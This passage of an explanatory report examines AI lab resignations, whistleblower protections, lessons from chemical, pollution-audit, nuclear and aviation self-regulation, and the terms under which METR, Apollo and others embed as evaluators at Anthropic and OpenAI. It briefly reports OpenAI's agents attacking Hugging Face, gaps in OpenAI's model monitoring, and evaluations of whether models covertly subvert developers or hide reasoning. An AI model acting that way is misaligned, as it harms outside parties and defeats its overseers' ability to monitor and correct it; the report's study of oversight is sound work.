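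David Robinson, a leader on OpenAI's safety team, resigned around the time of the October dismissals. An Associated Press report on KSL quotes him as saying that the voluntary accord between AI companies and the White House is "no substitute for hard law". He also said that the time between generations of models was measured in weeks and that serious safety challenges lay ahead. Robinson did not present these policy comments as his reason for leaving, but they are informed criticism because he had helped to lead the safety work that self-regulation depends on.

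Two earlier departures had different causes. Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a public letter saying the world was in peril from several connected crises. He wrote that he had often seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but he didn't accuse Anthropic of breaking a particular promise. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same month because it had begun testing advertising in ChatGPT. She feared it would tempt the company to exploit what users confide to the chatbot. These departures were over very different things, so counting them together as "safety resignations" would be misleading.

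### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Staff who have not left have also spoken out. More than 1,100 employees of frontier developers had signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" by its launch in July 2026. Wang, who signed it, described it as a request for the US government to pace AI development, while the Journal described it as a call for an international effort to slow down so that safety research could catch up. The three dismissed researchers say nearly 400 of the signatories worked at OpenAI.

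Wang later put the total at 1,386 and guessed that this was 8% to 10% of all employees at frontier laboratories. Her guess implies a workforce of roughly 14,000 to 17,000.

These people still drew salaries from the companies they wanted to slow down, and many presumably owned shares that a slowdown could hurt. Coxon's worry is therefore shared by some who have stayed. The letter also suggests many signatories doubted that, without outside pressure, their employers would keep their promises to hold back.

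However, about nine in ten employees did not sign. Some must disagree with the letter, while others may have feared for their careers, disliked the wording or never seen it. Signing was also less risky than resigning, because the letter asked every company to slow down and accused none of them of misconduct. In September, Altman and Amodei endorsed the general idea themselves.

If OpenAI had wanted to fire people merely for signing the letter, it had hundreds to choose from, so Wang's signature is unlikely to be the whole reason she was among those dismissed in October. Her work with colleagues and outsiders to change what the company did would be a more plausible reason.

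### How much a departure proves

The two employees who reportedly warned OpenAI about its monitoring show why insiders' testimony is valuable. They knew about a specific weakness months before the public did, and OpenAI later admitted the weakness.

A resignation doesn't always come with that sort of information. Employees with the gloomiest views are the most likely to leave and to post about it. Some of those who leave have lost an internal argument, and others have a better offer or plan to start a rival. Those who stay aren't a representative group either. Their shares and access give them reasons to keep quiet, though some may stay because they think they can do the most good from inside.

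Departures are common in any case. SignalFire, a venture-capital firm, estimated in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's recruits and 67% of OpenAI's were still there after two years, which implies annual losses of about 11% and 18%. At those rates, a safety department of 200 people would lose between 21 and 36 a year without any scandal. These figures cover all staff. No developer publishes turnover for its safety staff, and there seems to be no public study that compares it with turnover among other employees. Kokotajlo claimed in 2024 that nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left, but without such data nobody can say how far above normal that was.

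Public warnings are rarer than ordinary departures. To illustrate how much evidence a warning provides, suppose, using invented rates, that each of a company's 200 safety employees has a 0.5% chance per year of leaving with a public warning if the company is careful, and a 2% chance if it is careless.

| Departures with a public warning in a year | Chance at a careful company | Chance at a careless company | Estimate that the company is careless, starting from 50% |
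|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 63% | 98% | 61% |
| At least four | 2% | 57% | 97% |

One employee's warning is weak evidence that a company is careless, because someone will probably give one even at a careful company of that size. Four warnings are much stronger evidence, but only if the employees decided independently to give them. OpenAI fired three researchers in October in a single decision, so their departures count as one event.

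The content of a warning can matter far more than the number of warnings. If an employee says their company did not monitor a particular test, an investigator with access to the logs can check. A former employee who says that AI will probably end in disaster may be right, but their job gives them less of an advantage in predicting that.

### Whistleblower protection

Whether the law protects an employee who reports a specific problem depends on where they work, what they report and whom they tell.

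| | Who is covered | What they may report | Whom they may tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees of frontier developers who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate |
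| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill in the US Congress | Employees and contractors, including former ones | Breaches of federal law on AI, failures to deal with substantial dangers, and security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology | Federal regulators and law enforcement, Congress, or people inside the company who can act |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers in a broad sense, including contractors and former staff | Breaches of EU law in listed fields, and since August 2026 of the EU's AI Act | The employer's reporting channel, public authorities, or in limited cases the public |

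California's SB 53 is the most relevant law to OpenAI and Anthropic, which are based in San Francisco. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. Coxon would probably not have been covered, because he worked on pretraining, and the act doesn't protect posts on X anyway. An older California law covers any employee who reports suspected lawbreaking to the government or a manager, but much of what worries AI researchers is legal.

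The federal bill, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover more people and allow them to report concerns to Congress. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it by 3 January 2027.

None of the three sets of rules clearly protects someone who reports a concern to an outside evaluator such as METR. An evaluator isn't a public authority, a manager or a colleague, even if it works in the company's offices. EU law lets an employer appoint an outside organisation to run its reporting channel, so a report to an evaluator would count if the employer had appointed it to do that. Otherwise the employee would need to report through another route as well. The "Right to Warn" letter of 2024 asked companies for a channel to an independent expert body, but neither SB 53 nor the federal bill created one.

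Company policies could fill the gap. In October 2024, OpenAI published a policy that promises not to retaliate against staff who raise concerns in good faith. The same month, Anthropic promised to protect staff who report breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In October 2026, Anthropic went further and told employees to share information with METR's embedded staff, but it excluded some subjects, including model architectures, because of the risk of leaks. An employee who, like Balesni, was worried about a design that hides a model's reasoning might therefore be unable to explain the problem to METR.

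Korbak and Balesni also raised concerns inside OpenAI, which may help them more under SB 53 than anything they told outsiders. They would have to show reasonable cause to believe they were reporting a specific and substantial danger, which could be difficult for a proposal about designs that companies might adopt later. But if they could show that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have fired them anyway, and to do so it would need to show a court the evidence it has kept from the public.

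## How self-regulation and paid audits worked in other industries

Chemical makers, Indian textile mills, nuclear power companies and Boeing have checked their own safety or paid someone else to check it. Like frontier developers, they could lose money by reporting bad news. Researchers or official inquiries have examined how well each arrangement worked.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

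In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Accidents like this hurt the reputation of every chemical company, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The main US trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and six codes that all its members had to adopt.

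The codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but it chose by how much and could comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and no outsider had to verify the assessment. One of the association's board members described the approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a persistent offender but had never done so by the late 1990s.

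*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether members of Responsible Care cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. Larger US factories must report their emissions of certain toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency. King and Lenox used these figures from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 companies. About 130 of those companies were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

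King and Lenox weighted emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Because big factories emit more than small ones, they then estimated what a factory of a given size and type would normally emit in a given year, and scored each factory by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate. A company's score was the average of its factories' scores, weighted by factory size.

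Members were dirtier than similar companies outside the programme, and they also improved more slowly. The industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, with faster progress after 1990. That acceleration came from non-members, while members kept improving at roughly their earlier rate.

The evidence that membership did not speed up improvement is stronger than the evidence that it slowed improvement down. The slowdown is no longer statistically significant in a stricter test that controls for fixed differences between companies, though that test relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other companies did, which would make them look dirtier.

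King and Lenox explain the results partly by adverse selection, in which a scheme attracts the least desirable participants. A dirty company gains more than a clean one from a badge that makes the two look alike, and it will want the badge if nobody can withhold or revoke it. They also discuss moral hazard: a company may make less effort once it has the badge because it is under less pressure. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds free riding, in which a company benefits from the better reputation that its competitors' efforts have earned for the whole industry.

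Moral hazard seems to fit the evidence better than adverse selection. Many members had belonged to the association before Responsible Care existed, so they can't have joined to get the badge, and King and Lenox found no rush of dirty companies into the programme after 1990. Under either explanation, a dirty company was more likely to have the badge than a clean company of the same size, so an observer who saw the badge should have thought slightly worse of the company.

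Not everyone agrees that the programme failed. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which investigated the 2010 spill, cites an analysis that credits Responsible Care's success to executives who pressured laggards at industry meetings. That analysis assumes a success that King and Lenox could not find in the emissions data. By 2002 the industry had made the programme stricter, replacing the codes with a new management system and adding a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

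### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that are likely to pollute heavily to hire an outside auditor. The audit firm visits the factory three times a year, measures its air and water pollution, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. Under the original system, the factory chose the audit firm and paid it. A court had added safeguards. A firm could audit the same factory for no more than three years in a row, and it could lose its licence for a false report.

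In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that these safeguards had not kept the auditors honest. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile mill, the most common type of factory in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

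The researchers sent independent engineers to measure the pollution again. The auditors had reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59% did. The auditors had also put 73% of factories at between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a reading shows compliance without looking suspiciously good. The engineers put only 19% in that range.

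With the regulator's help, the researchers then tried a different system. They took all 473 factories in two industrial regions that had to have such an audit and randomly chose about half for the new rules, which applied in 2009 and 2010:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
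3. Engineers made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that falsely showed compliance, all pollutants | 29% | 5% |
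| Auditors' particle readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' particle readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, though auditors still reported suspiciously many factories as just below the limit. Some audit firms, including 15 of the 34 active in 2010, worked under both the old and new rules at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the factories under the new rules. The improvement therefore came from the change in incentives rather than from a more honest set of auditors, who would have reported honestly under both.

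Average pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL, the research network the researchers belong to, gives the reduction as 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

This pattern probably arose because an accurate audit was a serious threat only to factories that the regulator was likely to punish. When the regulator found pollution of less than 1.5 times the limit, it threatened the factory with closure or cut off its electricity in fewer than 10% of cases. When it found pollution above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70% of cases.

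The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one achieved. But reported pollution rose sharply when pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that this change had its own effect. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that auditors and the engineers who recheck their work might collude over a longer period.

In 2012, Gujarat's regulator approved a version with random assignment of auditors, fixed fees and rechecks, and introduced it in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the research. India has since adopted random assignment in national rules, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that unclear authority and a lack of transparency could still undermine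 the auditors' credibility.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The best-known success of self-regulation also began with an accident. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission called for stricter government regulation and told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards as well. That December, the industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

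The Deepwater Horizon commission considered the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as a model for the oil industry and described how it worked around 2010. INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years with a team of about 20. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest came from other power companies just for that inspection. The team spent two weeks at the plant and another three or four on preparation and review. INPO had about 400 employees and paid them as well as the industry did, so it could hire people who understood the plants.

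The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) graded each site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year its president gathered the heads of all 26 operating companies in a private room and read out every grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it there, and a plant that got a 5 had to shut down. The industry's mutual insurer also considered the grades when it set premiums, and a company that left INPO would probably have lost its insurance.

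The government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) carried out its own inspections, and INPO told it about serious problems at particular plants. In December 1984, INPO's inspectors began to report widespread safety problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including staff asleep on the job. The company's response did not satisfy them, and their concerns led the NRC to order the plant shut down in March 1987. An industry panel convened by INPO later condemned the company's plan for reopening, and several top executives lost their jobs.

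People usually judge INPO a success because of the industry's record since the 1980s. In World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, INPO's James Ellis points to improvements in nearly every measure of safety and reliability. For instance, automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor per year to none at the average reactor. Ellis had an interest in reporting improvements, but shutdowns are unambiguous events that would be hard for an operator to hide from the NRC.

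It is much harder to tell how much of this INPO caused. Every US nuclear operator belonged to it, so there are no non-members for comparison. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and the operators gained decades of experience. Peach Bottom is better evidence than the general trend, because there the peers found a problem and acted against one of their own members. However, more than two years passed between the first reports and the shutdown.

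INPO has missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught it. The Union of Concerned Scientists has accused both of not inspecting plants rigorously enough and questioned whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it. INPO keeps its grades secret, so the public can't judge for itself.

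### The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every new airliner sold in the United States, but it has never had enough engineers to examine every part, so it authorises some of the manufacturers' employees to approve designs on its behalf. In 2011 the Deepwater Horizon commission praised this practice as a "good example of industry and government 'sharing' experts". Major accidents fell from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to four or five in 1991, while the number of flights grew at least tenfold.

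A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both cases, flight-control software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high.

Since 2009 Boeing had chosen the employees who acted on the FAA's behalf, and they answered to Boeing managers. About 1,500 people worked in this part of the company, while the FAA office that supervised them had about 45. The official inquiries criticised the pressure on these employees and the information that reached the FAA.

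In 2019, an international panel of aviation regulators reported signs of undue pressure on Boeing engineers who did the FAA's work. A year later, a House of Representatives committee published the results of a 2016 internal Boeing survey, in which 39% of these employees said they had experienced such pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing had strong commercial reasons to hurry and to avoid extra pilot training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training to fly the MAX.

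The FAA also lacked facts that Boeing had. During development, Boeing made MCAS about four times as powerful, letting it move the plane's horizontal tail by 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing had not submitted certification documents describing the change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training said they did not. The House committee found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation in a simulator, a delay he considered potentially catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew the result but did not pass it on to the agency.

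In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury acquitted one of them the following year. The arrangement would have been weak even if nobody at Boeing had meant to deceive the FAA, because the agency depended on Boeing to tell it which changes needed closer review.

In 2020, Congress prohibited managers from interfering with employees who act for the FAA and required the agency to approve each of these employees individually. A panel of experts reported in 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and furloughs.

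### What the better schemes had in common

| Scheme | Who chose and paid the checker | Independent rechecks | Punishment | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, 1990s | Companies checked themselves | None | Expulsion, never used | None enforced the codes |
| Gujarat, usual system | The factory | Hardly any | Severe on paper | Mostly ignored the audits because it distrusted them |
| Gujarat, new system | Random choice; a central fund paid | 20% of readings | Lower pay for inaccurate auditors; penalties for the worst polluters | Received more accurate reports |
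| INPO | INPO sent its own teams; all operators paid | The NRC and insurers also inspected | Higher premiums, lost jobs, shutdown | Could close a plant |
| 737 MAX | Boeing | FAA staff, heavily outnumbered | The FAA could refuse approval | Lacked important facts |

Five arrangements in four industries can't prove which feature matters most, but they suggest that who pays the checker matters less than whether the company can replace it. The nuclear industry paid for INPO, but each company contributed according to the number of reactors it owned, and none could hire a more lenient inspector. In Gujarat, a factory could switch auditors, so auditors gained customers by being lenient. AI developers currently choose their outside evaluators and negotiate the terms, which is closer to Gujarat's old system than to INPO.

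Auditors also need to expect that someone will check their work, though checking a small share of it can be enough. If engineers recheck a random fifth of readings, there is an 89% chance that they will recheck at least one of ten that an auditor invented. Rechecks have to carry a consequence, but a severe penalty is not enough without them. Under the usual system in Gujarat, the law already allowed the regulator to strike off a dishonest auditor, but without rechecks the regulator rarely had the proof.

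Having a regulator isn't enough either. Regulators oversaw both Gujarat's old system and the 737 MAX, and they had strong legal powers but poor information. The NRC, by contrast, had its own inspectors as well as INPO's reports, and King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who called it a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King concludes that the more effective programmes use the threat of regulation or pressure from campaigners to discipline members, and often have third parties check compliance.

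The oil industry gives some further evidence that outside pressure changes how companies behave. From 2004 to 2009, offshore workers died more than four times as often per hour worked in US waters as in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. The Deepwater Horizon commission attributed the gap to differences in safety culture and regulation. It also warned against letting a trade association that lobbies run the industry's self-policing body. The American Petroleum Institute wrote safety standards while it opposed new safety rules, and an industry representative told the commission that the institute's standards had come to express the "lowest common denominator".

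### Where the comparison with AI is weak

The biggest difference is that AI has few settled standards to audit against. In Gujarat the limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and the auditor and the engineer measured them at the same place with the same kind of equipment. If their readings repeatedly differed widely, the auditor was probably cheating. Two honest evaluators can test the same AI model for help with biological weapons and reach opposite conclusions because they asked different questions or one pushed the model harder. A recheck would then show that they disagreed, but not who was at fault. Paying evaluators for accuracy would work even less well, because nobody could say what the accurate answer was, and evaluators might learn to agree with one another.

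A frontier developer also releases only a handful of major models a year. A 20% chance of a recheck on each report deters an auditor who files many reports, but an evaluator who misreports two models has a 64% chance that neither report is rechecked. To deter misreporting, a second team would need to recheck nearly all of the models.

INPO's members had advantages that AI companies lack. King and Lenox note that regulation limited competition among nuclear operators, so an engineer from one company could inspect another's plant without learning much that would win customers. An OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic's next model would learn a lot that OpenAI could use to compete. Nuclear plants also used a few known designs for decades, whereas AI models change so quickly that an inspection every two years would miss several generations.

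Outsiders have much less data on AI than on the chemical industry. King and Lenox could test the chemical industry's claims only because factories had to report their emissions by law, whether or not they belonged to Responsible Care. AI developers have no common count of loss-of-control incidents, so nobody could run the same study on the companies that signed the White House or Seoul commitments.

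The lack of standards matters less for some assurances than for others. An auditor doesn't need an agreed definition of a dangerous model to check whether staff monitored every test on a list, whether a safety team got the computing power it was promised, or whether the model on sale is the one the company tested. Two auditors with the same records should reach the same answers. But they would need access to the original logs, because a company that chose which logs to hand over could hide a missed test, much as Boeing's paperwork left out the stronger MCAS.

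## Evaluators inside the laboratories

An auditor can read a developer's original logs only with the developer's permission. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to admit a few embedded evaluators, who are employed by an outside organisation but work inside the company and use some of its internal systems. By then outsiders had been testing frontier models for more than three years, mostly on terms the developers set.

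### Outside testing before autumn 2026

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has done much of this testing. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations going back to March 2023, when the group tested GPT-4 and an early Claude. The testers did not get the final version of GPT-4 and could not train the model further, so they could not reliably judge whether the version OpenAI released was dangerous.

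Since then, METR has done most of its evaluations in partnership with the developer. The exceptions on the list are Chinese models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, which anyone can download. METR needs permission to evaluate an unreleased model from OpenAI or Anthropic, and a company that disliked one report could refuse access for the next.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) describes its terms for outside testers. Testers of GPT-5 received early checkpoints, which are saved versions of an unfinished model. Some also got versions with fewer safeguards or could read the model's chain of thought. In return, they signed non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviewed and approved anything they wanted to publish. Under the contract excerpts OpenAI released, the contract's terms and anything a tester learns from an unreleased model are confidential.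 A tester who found a serious fault in a model that OpenAI used internally but never released would have needed written permission to tell anyone.

OpenAI offered to pay all of these testers regardless of their findings, and some declined payment. METR takes no money for its assessments, though it accepts free use of the models.

Outside testers often had little time. In April 2025 METR complained that it had had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 model before release, and had run it only with simple agent software. It expected that more effort would have improved the model's results. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside testers had received both early checkpoints of o3 and the final candidates for release, but access to the right model is of limited use without enough time to test it. Rushed testing also biases the results in the developer's favour, because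 hurried testers are much more likely to miss a dangerous ability than to report one the model doesn't have.

In January 2026, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues described the same problem across the industry, where evaluators often had limited access to the model, limited information about it and little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term, which leaves developers plenty of room to provide very little. OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models in the summer of 2025, but only on released models, according to OpenAI.

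METR learned more when it began to review the companies' own arguments about risk. For its October 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR read unredacted drafts, sent the company written questions and interviewed staff. Early in 2026 it ran a broader exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company shared its most capable internal models and unpublished information about how its staff used and monitored AI, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR wrote each company a private report, and each company then approved what METR could disclose in the public one.

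Two short exercises in 2026 came closest to embedding evaluators. One METR employee spent three weeks early that year testing some of Anthropic's internal systems. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, beginning the day OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters story carried by CNA, describes the terms at OpenAI. The two researchers could use internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but they had an escort on site and worked on OpenAI devices that stayed in the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators had no right to disclose independently that it had done so.

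### The pledges and the dispute over publication

In his essay of 12 September, Dario Amodei promised evaluators the kind of access an employee has. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that evaluators would be able to observe training, speak to staff and examine how Anthropic builds and deploys its models. The same day, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match this with "employee-like access". Taken literally, the pledge meant that evaluators, like employees, could open a file without explaining why, or notice a worry in a chat channel and ask the person who voiced it.

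On 22 September, OpenAI published four areas for outside testing and seven principles for assessors. One principle was that the company should have time to fix findings before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This delay makes sense for a security hole, which criminals could use until someone closes it, but less sense for a finding that the company left a test unmonitored, because attackers wouldn't gain much from knowing that.

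Publication was the hardest part of the negotiations. In mid-October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. They also worried that evaluators might carry what they learned to a rival. That worry has some basis, since METR works with several competitors. METR (2026) describes its precautions, which include background checks, mock questioning to train staff not to reveal secrets by accident, and a rule that only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see its outputs. These precautions work well against carelessness, but they can't make researchers forget a clever technique they saw at one company before they visit another.

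According to CNA, a person familiar with earlier dealings told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect can also be relevant to a model's risks. For example, a new training method may explain both why a model is better than its rivals and why its reasoning has become harder to read. An evaluator can't fully explain that risk without mentioning the method.

METR published its own proposals on 14 October. It asked developers to allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and to disclose redactions and limits on access. For its own experiments on unreleased models, it wanted roughly the access to code and infrastructure, including training code, that an employee studying the same questions would have. Investigating an incident would involve reading transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour.

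METR also wanted the right to tell readers whether a company had redacted anything, and whether a conclusion depended heavily on the missing evidence. A company could still keep its secrets, but readers would know roughly how much they were taking on trust. Evaluators at OpenAI had lacked this right that summer.

### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Anthropic announced the next day that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between evaluators' understanding of a developer's systems and the developer's own.

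Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams, but they can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's findings on its risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly object to them as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open in negotiations. METR probably had a strong bargaining position, because Amodei had already publicly promised evaluators and few organisations can do this work.

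METR's terms are the best of three tiers that Anthropic is developing:

1. Evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
2. Evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly.
3. Evaluators have employee-like access, with publication rights similar to those in the second tier.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and has already published a pilot review of the previous report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights after the current review. SecureBio therefore hopes to gain something from the company it is reviewing, and it needs that company's approval to publish, though it may well be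 completely candid.

Accenture, the consulting company, has a more obvious conflict of interest. Its AI business, Faculty, will evaluate Anthropic's models, attack them to find weaknesses and assess whether they behave as intended. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly. The two companies have also run a joint business group since December 2025. Anthropic's criteria for independence rule out evaluators who hold its shares or depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, so it may not count as financially dependent, but it still has a commercial reason not to embarrass a partner. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. A favourable report from Accenture would therefore be weaker evidence than the same report from METR.

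METR avoids that conflict by refusing payment, which leaves it dependent on donors. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that "the problem, as always, is money" and that evaluators need a viable business model (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, from a copy in Formosa Deportiva). Donations can support a few teams of six, but perhaps not enough teams to follow every frontier developer all year.

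### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, the day California sued it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors. Apollo Research studies whether models deceive the people who train and use them. Transluce is a research laboratory that evaluates AI models for safety risks. Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. METR is the fourth. Their tasks differ a good deal, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, report:

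| Assessor | What it examines | How it will work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that its own tests and monitors missed | METR sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access |
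| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests | Uses models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and publishes some lessons |

OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to a second METR assessment, which would cover its monitoring. Goodfire's work looks more like consulting than an audit, since it mainly aims to help OpenAI's researchers improve their models. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but the public will learn only part of what Goodfire finds.

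Apollo has the most clearly defined assignment. It will assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subversion, that demanding tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. An evaluator can look for evidence against each of these claims, but not against most of the statements in developers' safety frameworks.

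Apollo and METR's team at Anthropic are the same size, so their terms are easy to compare:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Four claims, for specified models and periods |
| Staff and duration | Six people; no end date reported | Six people for four months |
| Systems | Roughly what the risk assessment teams can use, without customer data, privileged information or model architecture | Selected models and checkpoints, with relevant code, training data, test results and monitoring records |
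| Contact with employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Employees whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others |
| Payment and conflicts | METR takes no payment | OpenAI's 2025 policy was to offer payment; its new protocols cover conflicts and cooling-off periods |
| Redaction | Narrow categories; METR can object publicly | Confidential information; Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |
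| Right to publish | No company veto | Two reports, with a restriction on what employees say |

#### What employees say

Apollo can't publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that nobody monitored a model for one weekend in August. Apollo could search the monitoring records for a gap and publish what it found. If the records were missing or outside the agreed scope, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could disclose that OpenAI had declined an attestation, but not what the engineer had said.

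Engineers can be mistaken, and a careful evaluator would want to corroborate such a story anyway. A formal attestation is also worth more than a remark over lunch, because the company has to stand behind it. But Apollo can't ask for one without revealing what it has heard, and OpenAI might then be able to guess who said it. After the October dismissals, that risk gives an engineer good reason to keep quiet.

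Apollo also has to bring OpenAI in before having a substantive conversation with any employee who contacts it and is not on the approved list, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR story. To illustrate with invented numbers, if five of 400 employees know about a fault and the company approves 20 employees at random, there is only about a 23% chance that any of the five is on the list. OpenAI will not choose at random. It could raise that chance by approving the people who work most closely on the subject, or lower it by leaving out known critics.

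#### What OpenAI can withhold

OpenAI can limit what Apollo sees and what the public reads. It may keep information from Apollo because sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. It may then ask Apollo to redact confidential information from the reports, including evidence for their conclusions.

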